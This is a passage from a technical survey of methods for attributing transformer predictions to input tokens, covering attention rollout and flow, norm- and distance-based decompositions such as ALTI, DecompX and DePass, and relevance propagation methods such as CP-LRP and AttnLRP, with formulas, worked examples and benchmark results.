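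Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved a general version of this for decoders with attention but no residual stream. After $t$ layers, the share of token $j$ in the vector at any position satisfies

$$P^{(t)}_{ij}\le C\left(1-(j-1)\epsilon\right)^t\qquad\text{for } j>1$$

where $C$ and $\epsilon$ are positive constants below one. The limit shrinks toward zero with depth for every token except the first, which ends up with everything. The proof relies on the softmax, which never sets an attention weight to exactly zero, so every position always passes something back. The content of the text makes no difference to the final outcome. Restricting attention to a window of recent tokens slows the drift but doesn't stop it.

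Real models don't behave this way. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, trace the discrepancy to the residual stream, which lets a position keep its own information. They replace the fixed one half with a weight $\lambda_l$ for each layer,

$$R_l=(1-\lambda_l)\,I+\lambda_l W_l$$

and estimate it from the relative strength of attention and the residual stream in the model's forward pass. A smaller $\lambda_l$ moves the result toward recent tokens. They also prove that, under certain conditions, everything collapses onto the first token only if the $\lambda_l$ add up to infinity as the network gets deeper. Any fixed positive value, including one half, does add up to infinity, so the original form of rollout only slows the collapse.

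They tested this on 30 combinations of model and dataset, using gradients and word replacement to measure each position's actual influence. With the estimated weights, the average distance between rollout's profile and the measured one was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for attention alone. With the weights fixed at one half, rollout did about as badly as attention alone. Many of the profiles were U-shaped, with more influence at both ends of the text than in the middle, so part of the preference for early tokens is real.

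These profiles are averages over many texts. They show that the corrected rollout gets the typical influence of the fifth or the fiftieth position about right, but not that it would find "key" in a particular sentence. For some of the models, the matrices also took value vectors into account, so the weight on the residual stream may not explain all of the improvement.

### Generalized Attention Flow

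Rollout and flow use only the attention weights, which don't depend on the output we want to explain. They therefore give the same scores for "is", "are" and the difference between their logits. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) similarly objects that such methods show internal routing and don't measure a token's influence on the prediction.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025), in *Generalized Attention Flow*, bring the target in through gradients. For every layer, they build a table of capacities, which they call an information tensor, in one of three ways:

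$$\begin{aligned}\text{AF:}\quad&\operatorname{mean}_h\left(W_h\right)\\ \text{GF:}\quad&\operatorname{mean}_h\left(\max(0,\nabla W_h)\right)\\ \text{AGF:}\quad&\operatorname{mean}_h\left(\max(0,W_h\odot\nabla W_h)\right)\end{aligned}$$

Here $W_h$ is the attention matrix of head $h$, and $\nabla W_h$ is the gradient of the target with respect to each of its weights. AF is close to the original attention flow. In AGF, a connection has a large capacity only if it has a high attention weight and strengthening it would raise the target. The cut-off at zero discards connections that would lower the target if strengthened, so the scores can't be negative.

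The method then solves one flow problem for the whole text. It adds an artificial source connected to every position in the last layer and an artificial sink connected to every input token. A token's score is the amount that flows through it. In AF, this amount includes flow from final positions that the classifier may never use. The gradient versions exclude that flow because the last-layer connections into those positions have zero gradient.

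Solving for all the tokens together creates a new difficulty. The total maximum flow is always a definite number, but there can be many ways to divide it. Suppose 0.5 units reach a position that connects to both "not" and "good", each with a capacity of 0.5. All of the flow could go to "not", or all of it to "good", and the total would be the same. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht found that two equivalent ways of setting up the problem gave different scores for every sentence they tried. (The version by Abnar and Zuidema avoids this, since it solves a separate problem for each token and uses only the total.)

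Their repair is to add a penalty, called a log barrier, that keeps every connection away from both empty and full:

$$\max_f\;|f|+\mu\sum_e\left[\log f_e+\log(u_e-f_e)\right]$$

where $|f|$ is the total flow, $f_e$ is the flow along connection $e$, $u_e$ is its capacity and $\mu$ is a small positive number. This problem has exactly one solution. In the example, it would split the flow evenly between the two words.

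Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values, but this means less than it seems to. They define the value of a set of tokens as the sum of the flows through its members, calculated once on the full text:

$$v(S)=\sum_{i\in S}f_i$$

Adding token $i$ to any set then always raises the value by $f_i$, so its Shapley value is $f_i$ by definition. The same would be true of any list of scores, so the result does not show how the model's output changes when words are missing, which is what SHAP values describe.

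The deletion tests, run on encoder models trained on five classification datasets, are more informative. The table shows how far the probability of the predicted class fell after masking the highest-scoring tokens, averaged over masking 10% to 90% of the text. A larger drop is better.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
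| Rollout | 0.322 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| AF | 0.371 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| GF | 0.412 | 0.491 | 0.396 | 0.421 | 0.366 |
| AGF | 0.427 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.401 | 0.350 | 0.409 | 0.434 | 0.393 |

AGF had the best result of the 14 methods on every dataset except Yelp, where a form of relevance propagation reached 0.443. It beat the best older method by 0.127 on IMDB but by only 0.005 on Amazon and AG News. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht blame slang and typing errors for the weaker result on Yelp but did not test this explanation.

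Rollout did worse than raw attention on four of the five datasets, so combining layers does not help by itself. AGF beat AF on all five, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from the gradients. The flow calculation probably also contributes, since AttGrads, another method based on the gradients of attention weights, scored below AGF on every dataset. However, the flow calculation requires solving an optimisation problem that grows with the length of the text and is hard to run in parallel.

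### Follow-up attention for code

In *Follow-up Attention*, Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues (2022) combined attention weights across layers to predict where a programmer looking at one part of a program will look next, so that a code editor could suggest useful places to go.

Their method doesn't trace information along routes. For each token $i$ and layer $l$, it collects the attention that later tokens give to $i$, summed over heads, in a vector $f_i^{(l)}$. It then compares this vector with the one for another token $j$ in the adjacent layer, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors have the same direction:

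$$S_{ij}=\sum_{l}\cos\left(f_i^{(l)},\,f_j^{(l-1)}\right)$$

The score includes only tokens that come after both $i$ and $j$, since no others can attend to both. It is high when the same later tokens attend to $i$ in one layer and to $j$ in the neighbouring one. For instance, if much of the code that attends to a function call in one layer attends to the function's definition in the next, the method links the call to the definition, even if neither attends to the other.

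To test it, Paltenghi and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 25 professional developers at a large software company. In 92 sessions, the developers answered questions about programs in Python, C++ or C#, such as what would happen without a certain function call. They spent about five minutes on each question. The researchers gave the same files and questions to CodeGen, a decoder with 16 billion parameters, and extracted its attention weights.

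From each developer's eye-tracking session, the researchers calculated how strongly a look at one place led to a look at another, giving more weight to quick moves and long looks and correcting for the tendency to stay near the current line. They then compared the three most likely next lines according to the developer's eye movements with each method's top three. Follow-up attention matched 47% of these lines, while predictions from another developer's session on the same question matched 42.3%.

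Follow-up attention also did better than rollout, but the comparison was uneven. A decoder's attention runs only backward, so rollout cannot predict a move to a later line, yet 46% to 78% of the developers' moves went forward, depending on the task. Paltenghi and colleagues mirrored some of the simpler attention matrices to cover both directions, but they list no mirrored version of rollout. With mirroring, the maximum attention weight over all layers and heads matched 44.6% of the lines, and raw attention from the first layer matched 42.3%, so the gain from comparing adjacent layers was modest. The earliest layers were also the most useful, which suggests that the prediction depends little on the model's deeper processing.

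How follow-up attention compares with other developers also depends on the measure. When Paltenghi and colleagues compared the full ranking of lines instead of the top three, the correlation with developers' rankings was 0.49 for follow-up attention and 0.56 for other developers.

These figures measure agreement with people, which could make follow-up attention useful in a code editor, but they do not show which code determined CodeGen's answers. The study did not test whether changing a line that the method linked to another would change the answer. CodeGen's answers were at least partly correct only 39% of the time, compared with almost 70% for the developers. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer may have to point to lines that a competent programmer would ignore, which would lower its score on this test.

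## Counting value vectors, residual connections and feed-forward blocks

Rollout and the original attention flow use only attention weights, which fix how much of a vector a head copies but not how large that vector is. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.9 to one token and 0.1 to another, and the vectors it copies from them have lengths of 0.1 and 5. Their contributions then have lengths of

$$0.9\times0.1=0.09\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.1\times5=0.5$$

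so the token with the smaller weight contributes over five times as much.

Attention weights also leave out the residual stream, normalisation and the feed-forward block. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers added these parts to the analysis one at a time, mostly in studies of BERT and similar encoders. Those models are small by current standards, but newer methods for large decoders build on the same calculations.

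### The length of what a head copies

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring a token's contribution by the length of the weighted vector:

$$c_{ij}=\lVert a_{ij}\,f(x_j)\rVert,\qquad f(x_j)=v_jW_O$$

For a layer with several heads, the method adds the heads' vectors before taking the length, so opposite contributions cancel.

Many of BERT's heads give very high weights to the separator token that marks the end of a passage, yet earlier work had found that changing those weights did not affect BERT's predictions of masked words. The norm-based analysis by Kobayashi and colleagues helped to explain this by showing that the vectors copied from separators tend to be short where the weights are large, so a head that attends to a separator copies very little from it. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separators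 and −0.06 for ordinary words. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although their attention weights were not systematically lower.

The main test used a German–English translation model. For each English word, the researchers took the German word with the largest contribution and compared the pair with alignments made by people. In the best layer, the error rate was 25.0% for vector lengths and 29.8% for attention weights. Two standard alignment programs had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%.

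These figures depend heavily on the choice of layer, since the averages over all layers were 60.4% and 68.5%. The layer with the longest contributions was best when the researchers aligned German words with the English word the model had just received as input. When they used the word it was about to output instead, the layer with the longest contributions had an error rate of 83.0%.

### Adding the residual stream and normalisation

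*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* extended the calculation to the whole attention block in 2021. The residual stream is easy to include, because a position's own vector $x_i$ simply joins that position's contribution to itself. Normalisation can also be split among the tokens. If the vector to normalise is $u=\sum_j u_j$, then each token's part becomes

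$$g(u_j)=\frac{u_j-\mu(u_j)}{\sigma(u)}\odot\gamma$$

The parts add up to the normalised vector, apart from the learned constant $\beta$. But this works only because every part uses the standard deviation of the complete vector, which the method treats as a constant.

Each addition changed the estimate of how much a position in BERT takes from other tokens in one attention block:

| What the calculation counts | Average share from other tokens |
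|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% |
| Lengths of the copied vectors | 85.2% |
| Attention weights, with rollout's fixed half for the residual stream | 48.6% |
| Lengths, with the actual residual stream | 22.3% |
| Lengths, residual stream and normalisation | 18.8% |

By this measure, rollout's fixed share of one half is far too high for BERT, and no single value would suit every token, since individual shares ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%. However, *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* objects that the residual stream dominates this ratio. After several layers, the vector a position keeps already contains information from other tokens, so keeping it doesn't mean preserving the original word.

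*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) extends the analysis from the attention block to the encoder layer. In BERT, a second residual connection and a second normalisation follow the feed-forward block, and GlobEnc includes both. It leaves out the feed-forward block's output, because a non-linear function cannot be split in the same way, so the block affects the scores only through the standard deviation in the second normalisation. GlobEnc then multiplies the layers' tables together as rollout does, but without giving the residual connection a fixed weight of one half.

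For sentiment classification on the SST-2 dataset, the rank correlation between these scores and Gradient×Input was 0.77, compared with −0.24 for ordinary rollout. Using vector lengths with the residual stream gave a correlation of 0.73. Adding the first normalisation lowered it to −0.21, and adding the second raised it to 0.77. So including one more part of the layer can make the scores much worse if a later part that offsets its effect is left out.

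Computing GlobEnc and all the variants in the study took 5 seconds for 256 short texts, compared with about 2 hours for a gradient method that measured mixing at every layer. But the study measured accuracy only by agreement with gradients.

### Distance instead of length

The length of a vector does not show whether it pushes the output in the same direction as the other vectors or against them. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, therefore introduced ALTI, which scores each token by how near its vector lies to the attention block's output $y_i$. If $T_i(x_j)$ is the vector from position $j$ after normalisation, the score is

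$$c_{ij}=\frac{\max\left(0,\lVert y_i\rVert_1-\lVert y_i-T_i(x_j)\rVert_1\right)}{\sum_k\max\left(0,\lVert y_i\rVert_1-\lVert y_i-T_i(x_k)\rVert_1\right)}$$

The subscript 1 means that the length is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The usual length squares the entries, which would give more influence to the few dimensions where these models have extremely large values.

Suppose three tokens contribute the following vectors to an output:

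$$T(\text{key})=(3,1),\quad T(\text{to})=(-2,0),\quad T(\text{cabinets})=(2,0),\quad y=(3,1)$$

Scoring by vector length gives "to" and "cabinets" equal credit. ALTI gives 0.67 to "key", 0.33 to "cabinets" and nothing to "to", whose vector points away from the output. ALTI's scores better describe what the output resembles, but "to" did affect the output, which would have been $(5,1)$ without it.

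ALTI also combines layers by multiplying their tables. The researchers tested it by removing up to half of the highest-scoring tokens and averaging the fall in the predicted class's probability. These are the results for BERT:

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Verb number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.315 |
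| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

Most of the gain over earlier decompositions came from using distance. On SST-2, a version of ALTI with Euclidean distance scored 0.300, and replacing distance with length lowered the score to 0.134. Adding the second normalisation, which had mattered a lot for GlobEnc, made almost no difference to ALTI.

Like rollout, ALTI describes the final vector and not a particular prediction. It would give the same scores for "is" and "are", and it omits the classifier that turns the final vector into a class.

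### Blanking one value vector

All the methods so far leave out the feed-forward block because of its non-linearity. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) avoids the problem with Value Zeroing, which reruns a layer with one token's value vector set to zero in every head and measures how much the output at each position changes:

$$C_{ij}=1-\cos\left(\tilde{x}_i,\;\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}\right)$$

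Here $\tilde{x}_i$ is the layer's normal output at position $i$, and $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$ is its output without the value vector of token $j$. The layer computes both outputs with its actual feed-forward block, so the method doesn't need to approximate that block. The queries, keys and attention weights stay the same, whereas deleting the whole token would change the attention weights on all the other tokens.

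The method requires rerunning each layer once for every token. Like leave-one-out, it can underestimate the contributions of two words that supply the same information.

The tests used short sentences in which a single word determines the correct form of a masked word, as "pictures" determines the choice between "were" and "is". Value Zeroing scored these determining words higher than the other layer-by-layer methods did. The study combined the scores across layers with rollout and compared the results with the effect of blanking out each input word. For a fine-tuned BERT, the rank correlation was 0.31 for Value Zeroing, 0.19 for ALTI and −0.09 for GlobEnc. GlobEnc's close agreement with gradients on sentiment therefore didn't carry over to this task and measure. Even 0.31 is low, but when only one word matters, the ranking of the other words is probably mostly noise.

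### Keeping the vectors separate

GlobEnc, ALTI and Value Zeroing reduce each layer to a table with one number per pair of tokens before combining layers, which discards information that the next layer may depend on. Suppose the vector at "to" contains the grammatical number of "key" and a longer part that comes from "to" itself. If a head in the next layer copies only the grammatical number, all the credit should go to "key". These methods would instead divide the credit according to the whole vector and give most of it to "to".

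Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoid this by keeping one vector for every input token at every position:

$$x_i^l=\sum_k x_{i\leftarrow k}^l$$

where $x_{i\leftarrow k}^l$ is the part of the vector at position $i$ that comes from input token $k$. At the embeddings, each position contains only its own token. An attention block then updates every part with the same weights that the model used:

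$$z_{i\leftarrow k}=\sum_h\sum_j a_{ij}^h\,x_{j\leftarrow k}\,W_V^hW_O^h$$

The residual connection adds $x_{i\leftarrow k}$ to this, and normalisation uses the same split as before. Learned constants don't come from any token, so DecompX divides each one among the tokens according to how strongly their vectors align with it, ignoring the sign of the alignment.

For the feed-forward block, DecompX replaces the non-linear function $g$ with a straight line through zero and the point where the neuron actually is. If the tokens' contributions to a neuron's input are $\zeta_k$ and their sum is $\zeta$, token $k$ gets

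$$\frac{g(\zeta)}{\zeta}\,\zeta_k$$

and these amounts add up to the neuron's real output. Take a neuron that sets negative inputs to zero. If "good" contributes 3 and "not" contributes −1, the input is 2, the slope is 1, and the two words get 3 and −1. But if "not" contributes −4, the input is −1 and the output is 0, so the slope is zero and neither word gets anything. "Not" gets no credit for switching the neuron off, although the output would have been 3 without it.

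DecompX carries the vectors through the classifier in the same way. Every token gets a positive or negative score for each class, and the scores for a class add up to its logit. On SST-2, replacing the highest-scoring tokens with masks lowered the predicted class's probability by 0.627, averaged over different amounts of masking, compared with 0.416 for ALTI, 0.340 for Integrated Gradients and 0.307 for GlobEnc. DecompX also produced the largest drops on the three other datasets, by margins of 0.072 to 0.143.

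Leaving the classifier out of DecompX hurt its results more than leaving out the feed-forward blocks, and leaving out the learned constants made little difference. Much of its lead over ALTI and GlobEnc therefore probably comes from explaining the predicted class. Keeping separate vectors also helped, since DecompX still beat GlobEnc without the classifier, the feed-forward blocks or the learned constants.

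The drawback is memory, because a text of $n$ tokens needs $n$ vectors at each of $n$ positions. For 1,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, that is about 4 billion numbers per layer, or 8 gigabytes at two bytes each. The study covered only classification with BERT and RoBERTa.

### From a chosen logit down to the words

ALTI-Logit, a 2023 method for decoders, needs less memory and still explains a particular next token. As Arras and colleagues describe it, the method starts from the fact that the final vector is a sum of the outputs of all the blocks. It splits each attention block's output at the last position $n$ into vectors $o_j^l$ copied from the positions below. It then measures how much each vector adds to the logit of the chosen token $w$ and uses ALTI's tables $C$ to pass that amount down to the input tokens:

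$$A_t=\sum_l\sum_j\left(o_j^l\cdot u_w\right)\left[C^{l-1}\cdots C^1\right]_{jt}$$

where $u_w$ is the column of the output matrix for $w$. The last token also gets the direct contribution of its own embedding. If a head copies a vector from "to" that raises the logit of "is" by 2, and ALTI attributes 60% of that vector to "key", then "key" gets 1.2. The amount added to the logit is exact once the attention weights and the standard deviations are constants, but the division among words has the same weakness as any table of single numbers.

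ALTI-Logit doesn't trace the feed-forward blocks at all. Apart from learned constants, its scores satisfy

$$\sum_t A_t+\sum_l \mathrm{FFN}_l(n)\cdot u_w=\mathrm{logit}_w$$

If a feed-forward block at "cabinets" detects a singular subject and raises "is", the credit stays with the block and none reaches "key". ALTI-Logit needs a second, specially written forward pass after the normal one. Its developers applied it to GPT-2, OPT and BLOOM, and Arras and colleagues extended it to Llama. Arras and colleagues report that it had given the best results in earlier comparisons with gradients, leave-one-out, rollout and GlobEnc.

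*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) uses these contributions to draw a graph instead of ranking words. The method starts at the final vector and works downward, keeping only the connections whose contribution exceeds a threshold. Like ALTI, it scores connections by how close they lie to the vector they feed, so the result depends on the chosen position and not on a chosen next token. One forward pass provides all the vectors it needs. Unlike a list of word scores, the graph could show, for instance, that information from "key" reached "cabinets" through "to".

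However, a strong connection to the final vector may not matter for the answer. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) used Information Flow Routes to rank input tokens for Llama-3.1-8B. The score was how much of the correct token's probability remained with only the top-ranked tokens, minus how much remained without them. On short factual prompts, Information Flow Routes scored −4.3, below the 8.6 for random rankings. It did better than random on questions about a paragraph, with 12.4 against 1.8, but not on film reviews. The method's main product is a map of routes, which can be useful even if it ranks tokens poorly.

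### DePass

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) returned to separate vectors and applied them to decoders with up to 70 billion parameters. It carries its vectors forward much as DecompX does, holding constant the attention weights, the scaling in normalisation and the outputs of the feed-forward neurons. The starting parts can be input tokens, attention heads, neurons or directions in the residual stream. The user can then measure each part's contribution to any token's logit or to any direction at a higher layer.

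The main difference from DecompX is how DePass divides a neuron's output. It uses a softmax over the tokens' contributions to the neuron's input:

$$\text{share}_k=\frac{e^{\zeta_k}}{\sum_m e^{\zeta_m}}$$

All shares are positive, even for a token that contributes −1. Because $e^0=1$, tokens that contribute nothing also get a share, and in long texts these shares add up. If "key" contributes 2 and each of 100 other tokens contributes 0, "key" gets only 7% of the neuron's output, whereas DecompX would give it all of the output.

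Hong and colleagues tested DePass on prompts that placed false statements before a question. They trained a linear classifier to recognise untruthful internal vectors, used DePass to find which prompt tokens had pushed the vectors in that direction, and masked those tokens. For comparison, an existing method called TACS masked the same number of tokens but chose those whose own vectors looked untruthful. On one dataset, Llama-3.1-8B answered 60.6% of questions correctly without the false statements and 3.3% with them. Masking raised accuracy to 16.0% with TACS and 59.2% with DePass.

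DePass won 10 of the 12 comparisons across six models and two datasets and lost two, both with Qwen2 models. The results suggest that tracing a high-layer vector back to its source can be more useful than assuming it still represents the word at its position.

Results for ordinary next-token predictions are less consistent. On Llama-2-13B, masking DePass's top-ranked tokens lowered the probability of the answer more than masking those chosen by gradients or attention weights. In Jantsch and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, DePass scored lower than attention weights averaged over the model, with 16.3 against 19.2 on factual prompts, 59.2 against 72.4 on questions about a paragraph, and −15.8 against 11.5 on film reviews. The softmax may have contributed to the poor result on reviews, but it can't fully explain it, because DePass did reasonably well on the paragraphs, which are also long.

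DePass can also be slow. Jantsch and colleagues timed it at 15 seconds on the factual prompts and about 91 minutes on the paragraph questions. Their own method, which sends the target backward once instead of sending every part forward, took 5 seconds and about 2 minutes.

### The cost of freezing attention

The methods differ in how they treat the feed-forward block, but all of them hold the attention weights constant:

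| Method | Feed-forward block | Chosen output | Cost for $n$ tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-based analysis | Left out | No | One forward pass |
| GlobEnc, ALTI | Left out, except for GlobEnc's scaling | No | One forward pass and a table per layer |
| Value Zeroing | Rerun in full | No | $n$ reruns of each layer |
| DecompX | Straight line through zero | Any class | One pass with $n^2$ vectors per layer |
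| ALTI-Logit | Counted but not traced | Any next token | Two forward passes |
| Information Flow Routes | Scored as one connection | Position only | One forward pass |
| DePass | Shared out by a softmax | Any next token or direction | One pass with $n^2$ vectors per layer |

The effect of a small input change on a head's output splits into two sums:

$$d\left(\sum_j a_{ij}v_j\right)=\sum_j a_{ij}\,dv_j+\sum_j v_j\,da_{ij}$$

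Freezing the attention weights removes the second sum, which is the change in where the head looks.

One of the prompts in Hong and colleagues' tests shows why this matters. The first sentence introduces Eleanor and Deanna, and the second stops after "Eleanor wanted to give a watermelon to". The answer is "Deanna", and the second "Eleanor" is what rules out the other name. Imagine that one head does all the work. It gives a weight of 0.9 to "Deanna" and 0.1 to the first "Eleanor", and copying either name in full would move the logit difference between the two answers by 4 in that name's favour. The output is

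$$0.9\times4-0.1\times4=3.2$$

With frozen weights, "Deanna" gets 3.6, the first "Eleanor" gets −0.4, and the second "Eleanor" gets no credit because the head copied nothing from it. Yet the second "Eleanor" decides the answer. If the second sentence began with "Deanna" instead, the two weights would swap and the output would be −3.2.

Freezing makes the parts add up exactly to the model's real vectors, which Hong and colleagues present as an advantage. But an exact sum doesn't show that the division is right. In the example, 3.6 and −0.4 add up to 3.2, but so would many other divisions, including some that assign credit to the second "Eleanor". DecompX and DePass divide the same neuron's output differently, yet the parts add up exactly in both.

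Freezing the attention weights is reasonable for tracing where copied content came from, but a poor choice for finding every word that affected the answer. Gradients include both sums, and AttnLRP, a form of relevance propagation, assigns relevance to queries and keys as well as values.

Jantsch and colleagues' method has a setting that divides credit between content and control (the queries and keys in attention and the gates in feed-forward blocks). On factual prompts, the rankings of input tokens were best with 50% to 70% of the weight on content, and the rankings of heads and neurons were best with about 20%. Giving all the weight to content, as the frozen methods do, was worse in both cases. Removing a token also changes the attention weights, so a deletion test favours methods that count this effect.

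## Propagating relevance backward through the network

DecompX and DePass carry a separate vector for every input token up through the network, which takes a lot of memory for long texts. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead works backward from the output score, which it divides among the units of the last layer. It then divides each unit's share, called its relevance, among the units of the layer below, and continues until it reaches the input. Bach and colleagues designed the method in 2015 to find which pixels led an image classifier to its decision.

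### Sharing out a score

Suppose a unit in a linear layer computes $z_j=\sum_i x_iw_{ij}+b_j$ and has relevance $R_j$. The epsilon rule divides this relevance among the inputs in proportion to what each one contributed:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_iw_{ij}}{z_j+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

If three inputs contribute 4, 1 and −2 to a unit, its value is 3. If the unit's relevance is 6 and $\epsilon$ is negligible, the inputs get relevances of 8, 2 and −4, which also add up to 6. Keeping the total unchanged in this way is called conservation. If it holds throughout the network, the relevance in every layer adds up to the output score.

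The constant $\epsilon$ limits the size of the relevance scores when a unit's inputs nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 4 and −3.9 sum to 0.1, so without $\epsilon$ a relevance of 1 would be split into 40 and −39. Setting $\epsilon$ to 0.1 halves these to 20 and −19.5, but they then sum to only 0.5. The learned constants $b_j$ also receive some of the relevance. As Arras and colleagues point out, the input scores therefore add up exactly to the logit only if all these constants are zero.

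Attribution for image models often uses other rules, such as one that counts only the positive contributions, which in the first example would give 4.8, 1.2 and 0. Arras and colleagues report that such rules suit convolutional networks better, while the epsilon rule works well for language. For a non-linear function of a single number, such as the one in the feed-forward block, the identity rule passes the relevance down unchanged.

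In a linear model without bias terms, the epsilon rule gives the same scores as leave-one-out with a zero baseline. A transformer also contains normalisation, products of attention weights and values, and softmax. Versions of LRP for transformers differ mainly in how they handle these parts.

### Early versions for transformers

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita and colleagues, 2019) used relevance to score attention heads instead of words, so the calculation stopped at the encoder layer under study rather than continuing back to the input.

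Chefer and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, combined relevance with gradients and attention, and applied the result to models of images and of text. For each layer, they build a table

$$\bar A_l=I+\operatorname{mean}_h\left(\max(0,\nabla W_h\odot R_h)\right)$$

where $R_h$ is the relevance of head $h$'s attention weights and $\nabla W_h$ is the gradient of the target with respect to them. They multiply these tables together as rollout does. A connection gets a high score if it received relevance and strengthening it would raise the target, so the result depends on the chosen output. In a second paper that year, they replaced $R_h$ with the attention weights themselves, which removed the need for LRP. Generalized Attention Flow later used the same product of weights and gradients for its capacities. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating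 Important Information* (2024) instead kept the relevance and gave prominence to the part that passes through heads it identifies as important.

Arras and colleagues object that Chefer and colleagues' relevance-based version doesn't conserve relevance inside the attention block. The method rescales the scores afterwards to correct the total, which hides where relevance was lost. Its cut-off at zero also rules out negative scores, as in Generalized Attention Flow.

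### CP-LRP

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out where Gradient×Input fails to conserve relevance. One place is normalisation. If $x$ is the vector before normalisation and $y$ the vector after it, the totals satisfy

$$\sum_i R(x_i)=\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}(x)}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

where this $\epsilon$ is the tiny constant that keeps the layer from dividing by zero. The factor in brackets is therefore close to zero, and nearly all the relevance disappears. The reason is that doubling every entry of a vector hardly changes its normalised version, so the effects of the separate entries cancel.

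For example, a simplified normalisation that divides a vector by its length turns $(3,4)$ into $(0.6,0.8)$. If the target is the first output, 0.6, Gradient×Input assigns the two inputs 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to zero. Treating the length as a constant gives 0.6 and 0 instead.

In a GPT-style model, every logit is computed from a normalised final vector, so the relevance scores sum to about zero after the first step backward. Consistent with this, Jantsch and colleagues found that on factual prompts, the sum of the Gradient×Input scores differed from the logit by an average of 101% of the logit's size, about what we would expect if the scores summed to zero. The scores could still rank the words usefully, but they no longer add up to the logit.

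Attention also breaks conservation. Ali and colleagues show that, if the match scores and the token vectors are centred on zero,

$$\sum_j R(x_j)+\sum_i R(x'_i)=\sum_i R(y_i)+2\sum_i \mathrm{Cov}_i(q_i,x)^{\top}\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_i}$$

Here $x_j$ are the vectors a head attends to, $x'_i$ are the vectors at the positions it attends from, $y_i$ are the outputs and $f$ is the target. The last term depends on how the match scores $q_i$ vary together with the token vectors. Since the model computes the scores from those same vectors, the term is unlikely to be zero, and some heads receive too much or too little relevance.

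Ali and colleagues' solution, which later papers call CP-LRP after the "conservative propagation" in its subtitle, is to hold both the attention weights and the standard deviations constant. Both steps are then linear, and the epsilon rule applies. For each entry of the value vectors, with $o_i=\sum_m a_{im}v_m$ as the head's output,

$$R(v_j)=\sum_i\frac{a_{ij}v_j}{\sum_m a_{im}v_m}\,R(o_i)$$

CP-LRP assigns all of the relevance to the values and none to the queries or keys, so it misses the same effects as the forward methods that freeze attention. In the earlier watermelon example, it assigns no relevance to the second "Eleanor".

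Ali and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, tweets and dialogue, and on transformers that process images and molecules as graphs. It beat the older methods in most tests. Their version used ordinary gradients in the feed-forward block, and later implementations added the identity rule there.

### AttnLRP

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, let relevance reach the queries and keys. Wherever the model multiplies two quantities, their method gives half of the relevance to each:

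$$z=ab\quad\Rightarrow\quad R_a=R_b=\tfrac12R_z$$

In an attention head, half of the relevance goes to the values and half to the attention weights. The second half must then pass backward through the softmax, which turned the match scores $s_j$ into the weights $a_j$. The rule comes from a first-order approximation:

$$R(s_j)=s_j\left(R(a_j)-a_j\sum_m R(a_m)\right)$$

Each score is a product of a query and a key, so half of its relevance goes to each of them.

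Take the watermelon example again, with match scores of 2.2 for "Deanna" and 0 for the first "Eleanor", which produce the weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The output is 3.2. AttnLRP divides it as follows:

| Part of the head | Relevance |
|---|---|
| Value of "Deanna" | 1.80 |
| Value of the first "Eleanor" | −0.20 |
| Query at the last position | 0.40 |
| Keys | 0.40 |
| Lost in the softmax | 0.81 |

(The figures add up to 3.21 because of rounding.) The 0.40 at the query can now pass back through earlier layers to whatever influenced that query, including the second "Eleanor".

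But the softmax rule loses relevance, a quarter of the total in this head. Arras and colleagues justify the loss by comparing it to the share of relevance assigned to learned constants. A softmax produces positive weights even when every match score is zero, so part of its output doesn't come from its inputs.

The approximation also works badly when a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, because it has the same saturation problem as ordinary gradients. If the weights were 0.99 and 0.01, the relevance passing through the softmax would fall from 0.79 to 0.18, although the query would matter at least as much.

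Achtibat and colleagues evaluated the method on LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision transformers, and found it more faithful than the alternatives. The method assigns relevance to every neuron as it works back from the output to the input, so it can also explain internal units.

### Both methods in one backward pass

A program doesn't need to apply these rules one at a time. Suppose a layer's outputs already have relevance $R_j=z_jg_j$, where $g_j$ is the gradient of the target with respect to $z_j$. With $\epsilon=0$, the epsilon rule gives

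$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{x_iw_{ij}}{z_j}\,z_jg_j=x_i\sum_jw_{ij}g_j=x_ig_i$$

which is Gradient×Input. Linear layers therefore need no special treatment. For the other layers, the program rewrites the forward calculation so that its result stays the same but its gradient changes. It does this with a standard software operation that tells the backward pass to treat a quantity as a constant. In the table, square brackets mark such constants.

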